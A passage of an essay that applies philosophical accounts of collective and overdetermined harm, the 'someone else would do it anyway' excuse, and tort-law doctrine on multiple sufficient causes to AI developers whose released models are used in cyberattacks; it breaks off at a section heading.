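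Nefsky's conditions may be too easy to satisfy. Fanciullo imagines that the only other source of water is a machine that will release either 9,999 pints or none. Your pint seems pointless, because everything depends on the machine, yet it appears to satisfy the conditions. A could raise a similar objection if it took 10,000 fake orders to crash the ordering system, A's model sent 100, and B's model would send either 15,000 or none. Whether the system crashed would depend only on B's model, but A's release would still count as possible help.

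Nefsky could reply that only people's acts count towards the shortage. Fanciullo then replaces the single machine with 9,999 machines, each holding one pint and as likely to release it as a person would be. He finds it hard to believe that you would have a reason to add your pint alongside 9,999 people but none alongside 9,999 machines.

### Making a harm more secure

Gunnemyr and Touborg agree with Nefsky that a person can have a reason to act without making a difference to whether something happens. They explain this by how *secure* the outcome is, meaning roughly how much would have to change for the outcome to be different. In one of their examples, two engineers notice a fault in a nuclear reactor, and each presses a button that is enough to shut it down safely. Neither engineer makes the difference between safety and disaster, but each makes safety more secure, because two things would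 have to change for a disaster to happen instead of one.

The account applies to harms in the same way. Three people who own boats on a lake can each choose a cheap toxic paint or a more expensive safe one, and the lake's ecosystem will collapse if two or more choose the toxic paint. All three do, so two of them would have had to choose differently to prevent the collapse. If one had chosen the safe paint, the ecosystem would still have collapsed, but only one more owner would have had to switch to prevent it. Each owner therefore had a reason to use the safe paint.

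With A's, B's and C's models all available, all three developers would have had to withhold their models to stop the attacker. If A had withheld its model, only B and C would still have had to do so. A's release therefore made the harm more secure, and so did B's and C's. The account also works for the case of five models, any two of which are enough. With all five available, four developers would have had to withhold their models. If one had done so, only three more would have had to. We can say that each developer had a reason to withhold its model without choosing between the five overlapping groups of four.

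Gunnemyr and Touborg also require that a genuine process connect an act to an outcome before the act counts as a cause. Such a process connects A's model to the lost records, but none connects B's or C's. So all three developers had a reason not to release their models, but only A's release caused the harm. These verdicts are attractive because they preserve the natural judgement that A's model did the damage, without implying that B and C behaved any better.

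As with Parfit's rule, however, we have to take the attacker's decision as given. If we let that decision vary, the harm was always one change away from not happening, whether or not A released its model. Gunnemyr and Touborg consider the options open to the people involved at the time of the act, so we can leave out a decision that the attacker had not yet faced when the developers chose what to release.

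This restriction also affects late releases. If C releases its model after A and B have released closed ones, A and B can still strengthen their safeguards, so C's release makes the harm more secure. But if B's model is open-weight and already in circulation, B cannot recall it. No developer could then stop the attacker, so C's release does not make the harm more secure. The account agrees with Nefsky's on this point.

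Gunnemyr and Touborg can also explain why the no-difference argument is tempting. People who say that an act made no difference treat everyone else's choices as fixed. If we hold B's and C's releases fixed, A has no reason to withhold its model. But B and C can reason the same way, and each developer will then treat the other two releases as settled, although all three are still deciding what to do.

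Gunnemyr and Touborg's account leaves open how strong these reasons are, and they do not try to say when one is strong enough to make a release wrong. With a hundred closed models on the market, releasing one more would still make the harm slightly more secure, so its developer would have a reason not to release it. That reason might be very weak, and the developer might have much better reasons to release it.

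### The chance of making a difference

Shelly Kagan defends a reply that largely keeps premise (2). As Gunnemyr and Touborg explain it, if we judge by all the facts, an engineer whose colleague also pressed a button had no reason to press one. But the engineer did not know what the colleague would do. Pressing the button might have made the difference between a safe shutdown and a disaster, so it was the better choice on the evidence available. Similarly, an act that probably changes nothing can be wrong because it might trigger a harm.

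Suppose A expects 1,000 attackers a year to look for a model, and thinks each has a 95% chance of finding an equally good one elsewhere. If every attack with such a model succeeds, A should expect its release to add 50 successful attacks a year. The expected number is the same if A instead thinks there is a 5% chance that nobody else will offer such a model that year, in which case its release would add all 1,000 attacks. Either way, A can truthfully say that its model probably made no difference to any particular attack, but that fact does not justify the release.

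Parfit also warned against ignoring small chances. He considered a voter with a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election, when the country had about two hundred million people. If the better candidate's victory would benefit the average American by more than half the burden of casting the vote, the expected benefit of voting exceeds that burden. He also pointed out that engineers should not ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance that a reactor component will cause a catastrophe, because with many components in many reactors, the risk will soon have been repeated a million times. When an AI model is widely used, a small chance of harm from each use is also repeated many times.

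Kagan argues that every case of this kind must contain a threshold at which one more contribution matters. Nefsky disputes this for cases like the water cart, where no single drop seems to make a noticeable difference. The disagreement matters less for an intrusion, because an attacker either has a good enough model or doesn't.

On Kagan's approach, whether a developer acted well or badly depends on what it had reason to believe when it released its model. If A, B and C had the same evidence, they acted equally well or badly, even though the attacker later chose A's model. If A released first, when its rivals' plans were uncertain, it took a greater risk than C did by releasing last. C could not improve its moral position by failing to find out what was already available, because what matters is what C *ought* to have believed.

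But the reply fails when a developer knows that the harm is overdetermined. If C is certain that every attacker already has an equally good model and always will, the chance that C's release will make a difference is zero, and so is the expected harm. Kagan's approach would find nothing wrong with the release, even if an attacker later used C's model. If the other models were closed, Gunnemyr and Touborg would still give C a reason not to release, because A and B could strengthen their safeguards, even if C were sure that they wouldn't.

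Parfit's draft discusses a similar case, in which X and Y have made no agreement but each is certain that the other will shoot. Neither can be condemned for the expected results of firing, so Parfit asks why they fired. They might have been following orders, as in a firing squad, or each might have wanted to spare the other sole responsibility for the death. Parfit thinks acting from such motives may deserve blame, depending on the details. He is more lenient towards people who add to pollution that has already done all the damage it can, because they may only be avoiding a cost that would achieve nothing. C could say the same about the cost of safeguards.

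To use that defence, C would need to be certain that every attacker could easily switch to a model that works as well as C's. If C's model is as reliable as the best closed models that AISI and CAISI tested, and the only alternative is the much less reliable Kimi K3, many attacks that succeed with C's model would fail without it.

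## The argument that someone else would supply it anyway

Suppose that only developer A has a model that can carry out the intrusion. A expects B to release one within months, so it says that withholding its own would be pointless. In the cases of collective harm, we could use Parfit's principle to condemn A, B and C as a group because all three had acted, but here only A has. A's excuse resembles pre-emption, except that the backup is a release by B that A only predicts. Once A has released its model, nobody can observe what B would have done otherwise.

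### Glover's weapons scientist

In his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the philosopher Jonathan Glover describes a scientist who is about to take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover worries that the same argument would excuse hired killers and police torturers, since someone else would always be willing to do their work. Yet he thinks the argument is very hard to answer for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences.

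One common answer is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. If every biologist worked on weapons, the result would be terrible. But the philosopher David Lyons argued that the question must describe the scientist's situation fully, including that an equally qualified person will take the job if he refuses. We then get the same answer as when we ask about his decision alone. Other philosophers limit how much of other people's behaviour the description may include. Glover replies that ignoring what others will do can lead to much worse results, as when a state in a nuclear stand-off disarms alone and is destroyed. Anthropic's argument against pausing while its competitors continue has the same form as Glover's reply.

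Glover finds more promise in side effects. If the scientist refuses, he can look for useful research to do instead. A refusal on principle may slightly change how his colleagues regard weapons work, and it leaves him free to campaign against that work without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, so fewer still buy it. A's release could start a spiral if customers came to expect the capability and rivals hurried to offer it. But Glover admits that side effects won't always outweigh the reasons for taking the job, since the scientist may be obscure, with a large family and no other job prospects.

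Glover separately addresses the excuse that an act makes only a *small* difference. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. They return a week later with moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers still lose their lunches. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm. The same reasoning applies when a substitute is good but imperfect. If A's release makes intrusions slightly easier for thousands of attackers, the effect on each may be too small to notice, but it still counts.

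### George the chemist

The case for taking a harmful job is stronger when the replacement would do more damage. In *Against Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist whose poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife has to work, which puts a strain on the family that is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older man replies that if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

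A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would probably say George should accept the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Bernard Williams doesn't think this settles the matter. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) distinguishes two of his criticisms of utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism. The first is that it makes people responsible for too much, including what other people do, and the second is that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, but a utilitarian treats it as one more preference, to be set aside whenever someone else is prepared to behave worse.

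Philosophers still disagree about exactly what the integrity objection is. On most readings, it supports someone who wants to refuse. An engineer at A who opposes the release is in George's position, and can decline to work on it even if a colleague will finish the job. The objection is weaker against the keen rival, who violates no commitment by accepting. It is also unclear whether a company has commitments like George's or only policies.

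Consequentialists can add that George would do some good by working less effectively than his rival would, though this may require deceit. *George the Chemist* (Talanker 2021) discusses a version in which the older chemist advises George to hide his views so that he gets the job instead of someone more eager. Glover had already considered a scientist who works as slowly as he can without being fired. He warns that constant lying at work is hard to keep out of the rest of one's life, and that self-disgust could defeat the plan.

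If George takes the job, his rival can't, because the laboratory has only one vacancy. But when a careful AI developer, A, releases a model, B can still release one too, and an attacker whom A refuses can then go to B. A might claim to be in George's position because its model would have better safeguards than B's, but that claim works only if A's presence keeps B out, takes customers or staff away from B, or leads B to adopt better safeguards. A would need evidence for at least one of these.

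### Selling arms to oppressive governments

Politicians have often defended arms exports in this way. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then British prime minister, saying in July 2002 that if Britain closed its defence industry, someone else would supply the same arms. In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British tear gas on peaceful protesters. Philip Hammond, the foreign secretary, called its origin "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought the gas from the United States.

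The political philosopher James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument and distinguishes two versions of it. A seller can claim that the sale made no difference, or that there was good reason beforehand to expect it would make none. Suppose the evidence before a sale suggests nobody else is offering the weapons in the same quantity or at the same price, but someone was. The sale made no difference, yet the seller had strong reasons not to make it. In another case, the evidence would have supported the sale, but the official who approved it never looked at it. Christensen thinks this official also acted wrongly in a sense, given what weapons are for.

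An AI developer is like the seller in the first case if it releases first and later finds out that a rival was a week behind, and like the official if it never checks what its rivals offer.

Quantity and price matter because another seller can drive prices down, which lets a government buy more weapons. Hammond's remark shows at most that tear gas was available elsewhere, not that the police would have bought as much of it from other sellers.

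Christensen also sketches an objection that would apply even to a perfect substitute. In another example by Bernard Williams, a soldier is about to kill twenty villagers but will spare nineteen if a traveller called Jim kills one. Many people who reject consequentialism think that Jim may do it, partly because that villager will die anyway. Victor Tadros changes the example so that the soldier means to kill only one villager and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it instead. Jim would surely be wrong to accept, although the villager is no worse off. Christensen notes that Jim intends the death, whereas many arms dealers only foresee that their customers may harm innocent people. Still, the dealer profits from the victims' vulnerability and from others' readiness to arm their oppressors, which Christensen considers exploitation.

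His main reply stays within consequentialism. He argues that an arms sale can harm the victims through what it expresses towards them, and that this harm adds to the total even when the material harm would have happened anyway. The reply applies poorly to AI, because an arms dealer sells to a government whose record the dealer knows, while a developer offers its model to the public, most of whom mean no harm.

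Christensen also sets aside any good that a sale might do, but a developer would want to count its model's benefits to legitimate users. If B would soon supply the same dangerous capability, though, B would probably also supply much of the same help to programmers and security staff. A developer that discounts the harm because a rival would have caused it should discount the benefits for the same reason.

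### Coal mines that need permission

A government selling arms can claim, without proving it, that others would sell them anyway. Applicants who need official permission may have to support the same claim with evidence, as coal companies have tried to do.

In February 2019 the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales refused consent for the Rocky Hill coal mine in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* [2019] NSWLEC 7. The barrister Josie Walker (2019) explains that the court decided for itself whether the mine should go ahead, rather than only reviewing whether an official had followed the law. The mine would have produced coking coal for steelmaking. The company's expert said that if Australian mines didn't meet demand, investors would develop mines in countries such as India and Indonesia, and emissions would be at least as high.

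Preston, the chief judge, found that this was not certain to happen. India had taxed coal and was expanding renewable energy, and developing countries might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines. Whether foreign coal replaced Rocky Hill's would also depend on supply, demand and price differences, and he would not assume it would without evidence about these. He added that an unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because a "hypothetical and uncertain alternative development" might cause it too.

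This reasoning leaves a gap. The NSW Land and Environment Court also found that other Australian mines, existing or already approved, could meet the demand for coking coal. That was a good answer to the claims that mining would move abroad and that steelmakers needed Rocky Hill. But it also suggests that steelmakers might have burned much the same amount of coal without the mine, which was the company's point. To show that the mine would add to emissions from steelmaking, one has to argue that extra supply lowers the price and so increases the total burned. The judgment also doesn't say what would follow if the alternative were certain. The climate reasons were not essential to the result, since the court would have refused the mine for its planning, visual and social impacts alone. (The refusal was itself overdetermined.)

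An American court had already made the argument about price. The US Bureau of Land Management (BLM) approved four coal leases in Wyoming that would extend the life of two mines producing about a fifth of the country's coal. The BLM had to compare approving the leases with refusing them, and it concluded that national carbon dioxide emissions would be much the same either way because other mines would make up the shortfall. In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit rejected this "perfect substitution assumption" in an opinion by Judge Briscoe. E&E News' *Court spurns BLM’s ‘irrational’ approach to climate review* called the ruling the first major one from a circuit court to address the theory directly.

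The court gave two reasons. First, the BLM had no evidence that other mines could easily supply another 230 million tons a year, or do so at a comparable price. It had not examined the country's coal reserves, how fast companies could extract them, or how much more the replacement coal would cost. Second, the court said the assumption was irrational in itself, because power companies burn less coal when it costs more. The BLM had said replacement coal would probably be more expensive. One of its main sources, a government energy forecast, included a scenario in which coal cost 52% more in 2030 than in the central forecast and the country burned 16% less.

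The court did not deny that other mines would replace most of the coal, but even a small unreplaced share matters when the quantities are large. The coal from the two mines would produce about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. If substitutes made up 90% of that, refusing the leases would have prevented about 38 million tons a year.

Briscoe and her colleagues ordered the BLM to revise its analysis but left the leases in force, and companies were already mining under three of them. American environmental law requires an agency to disclose the effects of its decision honestly, but the agency may then choose the more harmful option if it gives rational reasons.

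Later decisions have been mixed. Another challenge to a coal mine in New South Wales failed within weeks of the Gloucester ruling. Thomas, Smith and colleagues (2019) observed in *Does latest NSW Land and Environment Court decision dampen interest* that the law may require less of an emissions assessment than best practice does. In 2024 the High Court in London overturned permission for a coal mine at Whitehaven, whose developer claimed that its coal would replace American coal. The same year, Australia's Federal Court rejected an appeal against a minister who had relied partly on market substitution. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court told judges to give agencies much more latitude over environmental assessments. The BLM's unsupported assumption might still fail, but an agency with some evidence of substitution would now be harder to challenge.

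### Testing the prediction

The arms and coal debates suggest five tests for a claim that someone else would supply the same thing anyway. The table applies them to the first and sixth developers to release a dangerous capability.

| Test | First developer | Sixth developer |
|---|---|---|
| Would the substitute come? | Uncertain, because rivals keep their plans private | Yes, five models already exist |
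| How soon? | After a delay that may give defenders time to prepare | At once, for attackers who can get access |
| At what price? | Unknown, and the substitute may also take more skill to use | Known, though a sixth competitor may lower it |
| With what safeguards? | Unknown | Can be tested, at least in part |
| Does my entry make its entry more likely? | Probably, if it shows that the capability is possible or profitable | Less likely, though it may lead others to relax their safeguards |

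A claim can come close to passing every test even when the release adds many attacks. Suppose that A's release would lead to ten successful attacks a month for two years, or 240 in all, and that B's later release would add none. If A holds back, there is an 80% chance that B will release a model after six months, which would lead to nine attacks a month for the remaining 18 months. A can truthfully say that someone else would probably have supplied nearly the same thing within half a year. But without A's release we should expect only about 130 attacks (0.8 × 9 × 18), so the release adds about 110.

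That calculation assumes that B's timing doesn't depend on A's. If B hurried only because A released, and would otherwise have taken a year, we should expect about 86 attacks without A's release, so the release adds about 154. The relevant date is when B would have released if A had held back, and A can't establish that by pointing to when B actually released.

The sixth developer's claim is much stronger. If attackers can already use five models that work as well and cost no more, then on these figures its release adds no attacks. But if the safeguards on those five would prevent 40% of the 240 attacks, a sixth model with no safeguards adds 96. The sixth developer can therefore reasonably say that its release makes little difference, but only if its safeguards are at least as effective as those on the other models, or if an equally capable open-weight model has made everyone's safeguards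 easy to avoid.

Gloucester Resources had to satisfy a court or regulator on these points before it could open a mine, but developers generally don't have to before they release a model. If a government required permission for dangerous models, it could ask for evidence on each test and refuse to assume that someone else would supply the capability when a developer had no evidence.

### What AI developers have said

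People who build AI have used this argument. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, which became public during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that stopping AI development was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI later that year. Anthropic has described its existence as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

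Hinton's remark is the same excuse the scientist gives in Glover's essay. Altman and Anthropic instead claim, as George could, that their participation makes the outcome better than it would otherwise be. When a critic of marginal-risk arguments attacked the excuse online, a reader objected that people join companies like Anthropic because they think they are improving the odds of a good outcome, not because they think they add little risk.

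The critic had compared AI developers to a laboratory with poor security that runs a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. This risk would not become acceptable if another laboratory were just as careless. Like the airline comparison, this comparison fits accidents better than cases where a rival would take one's place. The critic also objected that developers who take their rivals' plans as given overlook the chance of an agreement to stop. That objection applies to both versions of the argument.

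The history of these companies is also evidence about whether one developer's entry encourages others to enter. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. Some of OpenAI's senior staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each new company could say that powerful AI was coming anyway and that it would handle the technology better than the others. None of them replaced another, and by 2026 all four were competing at or near the frontier. This doesn't prove that any of them was wrong to start, since Google might have moved just as fast alone and with less attention to safety. But founders who expect to replace a less careful developer should consider that they may only add another competitor.

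## Tort law when each cause was enough on its own

A company that says someone else would have supplied the same capability is usually predicting what its rivals will do, whereas a court hearing a victim's suit has to decide what caused a harm that has already happened. In the age of steam, American courts faced the problem of causes that were each enough on their own when sparks from locomotives started fires that merged. If either of two fires would have burned down a house by itself, neither was a but-for cause, so under the ordinary test the owner could not recover from anyone.

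### The merging fires

Jacob Anderson's property in northern Minnesota burned on 12 October 1918. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co.* (1920), he claimed that one of the railway's engines had started a fire in a bog beside his land in August. The fire smouldered for two months during a severe drought, then flared up on a day when the wind reached 76 miles an hour. The railway replied that other fires, of unknown origin, had come from the west and northwest and destroyed the property independently of the bog fire. Anderson answered that the railway's engines had started some of those fires too.

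The trial judge told the jury that if a greater fire had swept over the bog fire before it reached Anderson's land, the railway was liable only if the bog fire was a "material or substantial factor" in the damage. The jury awarded Anderson $2,162.83. On appeal, the railway relied on *Cook*, an earlier Wisconsin case, for the rule that it owed nothing if fires that were nobody's fault would have done the same damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court refused to adopt that rule. It said that if fires from two railway companies had merged, each company would have been liable for the whole loss, but under the Wisconsin rule a railway would owe nothing if the other fire's origin was unknown.

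The decision is a less clear precedent than its fame suggests. A Minnesota statute made railways liable for fires from their engines even if they had taken care. The court said it would have reached the same result without the statute, but it also doubted whether the evidence in Anderson's case raised the problem of causes that were each enough on their own.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court returned to the question in *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927). Sparks from a locomotive had started one fire, a second fire of unknown origin came from another direction, and the two merged before destroying Kingston's property. Wright considers this a clearer example than *Anderson* because the evidence seems to have established that each fire was enough on its own. The court held the railway liable for the entire loss. However, it was willing to keep an exception for a fire that merges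 with one of natural origin, such as lightning, and it expected the railway to prove that the exception applied. In Minnesota, the railway would be liable even if the other fire had a natural origin.

### The rise and fall of "substantial factor"

Lawyers still use the phrase from Anderson's trial, mostly because of the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics. It publishes Restatements, summaries of the common law that courts often follow but don't have to. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, traces the phrase to an article by Jeremiah Smith in the *Harvard Law Review* shortly before the First World War. Smith didn't object to the but-for test, but wanted a way to decide which of a wrong's many consequences the wrongdoer should be responsible for, a question American lawyers call proximate cause.

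The Second Restatement, published in 1965, used the phrase for both purposes. Careless conduct was a "legal cause" of harm if it was a substantial factor in bringing the harm about and no other rule excused it. Conduct generally couldn't be a substantial factor if the harm would have happened without it. The exception, meant for merging fires, applied when two forces were "actively operating" and each was sufficient to produce the harm.

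Wright shows that this wording was too narrow. In one example, a chain can hold 200 pounds until Bob carelessly lets it rust, and then it can hold only 150. Carol carelessly hangs 220 pounds on it, and it breaks at the rusty link. The extra weight would have broken a sound chain, and the rust would have made the chain break under a permitted load. But rust is not an actively operating force, so the exception doesn't apply, and neither Bob nor Carol counts as a cause. The same gap could affect cases about AI safeguards, because a developer may be at fault for something it failed to do.

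Courts also applied the phrase well beyond cases of merging fires. Stapleton, in *Factual Causation*, found that they used it to mean the but-for test, to avoid that test when two causes were each sufficient, and to disguise special rules that helped plaintiffs with gaps in their evidence. Weigand complains that the phrase has become commonplace in Massachusetts cases with several defendants or causes, although the but-for test could handle most of them. Jurors may think the phrase requires either less or more than but-for causation.

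Stapleton recommended that the Institute abandon the phrase and ask separately whether the conduct contributed to the harm and whether the wrongdoer should answer for it. The Institute agreed, and the relevant volume of the Third Restatement, published in 2010, has separate chapters on factual cause and scope of liability.

### Section 27 and its limits

Section 26 of the Third Restatement keeps the but-for test as the general rule, and section 27 covers multiple sufficient causes. Section 27 applies when several acts occur and each, without the others, would have been a but-for cause of the same physical harm at the same time. Each act then counts as a factual cause. In *Kingston*, the railway's fire and the second fire would each have been a but-for cause of the loss without the other, so both count as factual causes.

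The words "at the same time" exclude a fire that would have arrived the next day. A plaintiff must also show that each act probably *would* have caused the harm, not just that it could have. Weigand cites *June v. Union Carbide* (2009), in which a federal appeals court explained that a patient can't sue over every substance that could have caused their cancer merely by showing exposure to it. The section is worded for physical harm, so a company whose records were wiped might have to persuade a court that the rule applies to lost data.

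An official comment on section 27 extends the rule to acts that were not enough on their own to cause the harm. Such an act can be a factual cause if it was necessary to a set of causes that together were enough, which is essentially the NESS test.

### Working through the NESS test

The legal scholars Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the core of the test in 1959. They assumed that a cause must be either a but-for cause or enough to produce the harm without the competing cause. Wright dropped this and several other assumptions, and argued that the test then covers every kind of causal contribution.

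To apply the test to *Kingston*, we first list the conditions that existed when the property burned, including the railway's fire, the other fire, oxygen, fuel along the route, the absence of heavy rain, and property still standing when the flames arrived. If we remove the other fire from the list, the remaining conditions are still enough to destroy the property. If we then remove the railway's fire as well, they are no longer enough. The railway's fire was therefore necessary to a sufficient set of actual conditions, so it was a cause. Repeating the steps with the two fires exchanged shows that the other fire was a cause too.

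The final step excludes irrelevant facts. If the person who started one of the fires was wearing a pink ribbon, the conditions on a list that includes both the fire and the ribbon are enough to destroy the property. But they are still enough without the ribbon, so the ribbon is not a cause.

Now suppose the railway's fire burned everything an hour before the other fire arrived. The other fire could destroy the property only if it arrived while the property was still standing, and it did not. A list that leaves out the railway's fire therefore lacks a condition that the other fire needed, so the other fire is not a cause. The railway's fire is a cause because every condition it needed was present. The test gives the natural answer in this case of pre-emption, even though the property would have burned an hour later anyway.

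The GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues gives a harder example. A worker breathes in asbestos at five mines and falls ill, when exposure at any two would have been enough. No mine is a but-for cause, because the other four would have made him ill anyway. No mine was enough on its own either, so the main rule in section 27 doesn't apply. But the exposures at mines 1 and 2 form a set that is enough to make him ill without the other three, and that set is no longer enough if mine 1 is removed. Mine 1 is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so are the other four.

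A New York court faced a similar problem in *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904). Twenty-six mills each discharged a small amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made a landowner's property useless. The court held the mills liable, although none of them had done noticeable damage alone. Wright thinks the NESS test explains why this was right. If 20 discharges were enough to ruin the property, each mill was necessary to a set made up of itself and 19 others. Robertson points out in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* that the court reasoned differently, treating the mills as if they had agreed to pollute together because each knew what the others were doing.

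Wright handles unequal contributions by describing the larger one as "at least" a certain size. In Halpern's river example, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. The 60 kilograms are necessary to a sufficient set that also contains at least 20 kilograms from the larger polluter, so both companies are causes.

Wright accepts that jurors can't be expected to reason like this. He would have them ask first whether the harm would have happened without the conduct. If it would, they should ask whether the conduct was enough without the competing cause. If it wasn't, they should ask whether the conduct played any part, however small, in the process that actually produced the harm.

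### Objections to causal sets

Weigand mainly fears that courts will hold people liable for conduct that was neither a but-for cause of the harm nor enough to produce it. He thinks making one person pay for another's loss requires at least a real causal link, and that relaxing the but-for test weakens that link. He accepts an exception for merging fires, but only if each fire was enough on its own to cause the harm. He reads *Anderson* as requiring this, although the jury instructions required only that the bog fire be a material or substantial factor.

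A strict version of his position has an odd result in the asbestos example. If the worker had been exposed at only two mines, each would have been a but-for cause, and he could have sued both. If three more mines had also exposed him, he would have been wronged more often but could have sued none of the five. The no-difference argument has the same result.

Robertson raises a different problem with people who contribute very little. Eight people carelessly lean on a car parked at a mountain overlook, and it rolls over the edge. Seven of them each supply 33% of the force needed, and the eighth, Harriet, supplies 1%. Harriet and any three of the others supply exactly 100%, so she was necessary to a sufficient set. Under section 27 she is therefore a factual cause, although Robertson thinks no ordinary person would say she did any harm. Section 36 of the Third Restatement excuses her by placing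 trivial contributions outside the scope of liability, but Robertson would rather say she wasn't a cause at all.

In another version, the seven supply 25% each and Harriet supplies 2.5%. She is then necessary only to a set that includes just part of someone else's push, and Robertson finds such sets too imaginary to be useful. Wright could answer that a push of 25% is also a push of at least 22.5%, which is a plain fact about what happened. But that answer makes it very easy to count as a cause, so courts would have to rely heavily on section 36 to decide who is liable. A developer whose model sent 100 of the 10,000 fake orders that crashed a company's ordering system would probably have to rely on section 36 to avoid liability.

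Weigand and Robertson both think courts can often deal with unusual cases by treating the defendants as having acted together. That would seldom help the victim of an AI-assisted attack, because competing developers rarely have a common plan. Robertson also considers an idea from William Prosser, who wrote a leading treatise on torts. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), a company rented out a car with no brakes, and the driver hit someone without trying to brake. Neither failure was a but-for cause, because pressing the pedal would not have stopped the car, and the driver would not have used working brakes. Prosser suggested that each party had still deprived the victim of a claim against the other. If the brakes had worked, for example, the victim could have sued the driver for not using them. Few courts have adopted this idea, but it explains why it may matter whether the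 other party was also at fault, since the victim would have had no claim against an innocent party to lose.

Philosophers have a more basic objection, that we can't apply the NESS test without already knowing what causes what. In the pre-emption case, we excluded the late fire because it never reached a standing building. But a large fire a mile away, with dry fuel and a strong wind behind it, was also enough to guarantee the property would be gone by nightfall. To reject that set, we have to know that fires destroy buildings by reaching them, which is itself a fact about causes. Wright credits the philosopher Richard Fumerton and the legal scholar Ken Kress with showing that he needed to be more explicit about what he meant by "sufficient". He answers that the conditions in the set must complete a causal law, with every element actually present. It isn't enough for the harm to follow from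 them logically or by observed regularity.

According to that reply, the test doesn't explain causation to someone who has no concept of it. This limitation matters less in court, where experts can explain how fires spread or how an intruder moves through a network. The test helps organise their evidence when there are several competing causes, but it is less useful when the experts disagree about the causal process itself.

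### What wrongdoers owe

A finding that an act caused a loss doesn't settle how much the wrongdoer must pay. Section 27 leaves that to the law of damages, which the Institute took up in a later part of the Third Restatement. *Damages* (Sebok, 2024) discusses a 2022 draft's solution, which depends on the timing of the two causes and on whether both were wrongful.

| | The other cause was also wrongful | The other cause was innocent |
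|---|---|---|
| Both causes act at once | Both wrongdoers are liable for all or part of the loss | The draft takes no position |
| The wrongful act comes first, and the other event would later have caused the same loss | The first wrongdoer remains liable for the continuing loss | The first wrongdoer owes nothing for the loss after the later event |

The rule for two wrongful causes lets a victim recover for a loss that another wrong would have caused anyway. This may look too generous, but if each wrongdoer could rely on the other's misconduct, the victim of two wrongs would receive less than the victim of one, which Robertson considers deeply unfair. We can avoid that result by comparing the victim's actual position with the one they would be in if *nobody* had wronged them. If careless people had started both fires, Kingston would have kept his property in a world without those wrongs.

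This defence doesn't work when the other cause was innocent, because the victim would have suffered the loss even if everyone had behaved well. According to Sebok, the draft takes no position on simultaneous causes of this kind because the principle that wrongdoers must repair the natural consequences of their wrongs conflicts with the principle that they need not pay for what nature would have done anyway.

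When Robertson wrote in 2009, most courts that had considered the question followed *Anderson* and awarded damages even when the other cause was innocent. Michael Green, one of the two scholars who led the drafting of section 27, thought they were mistaken. Suppose a parachutist's parachutes have all failed, and someone shoots him dead a few seconds before he would hit the ground. The killer has taken only seconds of life and may owe almost nothing. But if the bullet arrives at the exact moment of impact, *Anderson* seems to require full compensation. Robertson agrees that the two results are hard to reconcile, but he would rather accept the tension than discard a long line of cases. His reason comes from the legal scholar Wex Malone, who observed that we can see, without a hypothetical comparison, that the railway's fire helped burn the property.

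In *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* (2022), Kohn warned that abandoning *Anderson* could protect people who were clearly at fault. In her example, a woman with asthma has lunch with two infected colleagues, one of whom knows she is infected while the other has no reason to suspect it. The woman catches the virus and dies. Her estate could sue the colleague who knew under *Anderson*, but would get nothing if an innocent sufficient cause barred recovery. The example works only if both colleagues infected her. If only one did and nobody can tell which, the estate has the same problem as the injured hunter in *Summers v. Tice*, and that problem calls for a different rule.

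Sebok also questions the draft's rules for successive events. For example, a careless driver ends the career of a basketball player with five years left on a contract worth $1 million a year. A year later, just before the trial, a doctor carelessly causes an injury that would have ended the career anyway. Under the draft, the driver owes $5 million, but would owe only $1 million if the later event had been a natural illness. Sebok doesn't see why the driver should pay more because the later event was wrongful. One answer is that the doctor doesn't have to pay for a career that was already over, so if the driver's liability also stopped after a year, the player couldn't recover the other $4 million from anyone.

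Sebok is also uneasy about letting an innocent event cut off damages. Suppose someone's negligence leaves a woman unable to have children, and a year later she contracts a disease that would have had the same effect. Under the draft, she could recover for only one year of the loss. Sebok would compensate her for a lifetime of loss, though he admits he may not have an airtight argument.

### Who pays, and who pays them back

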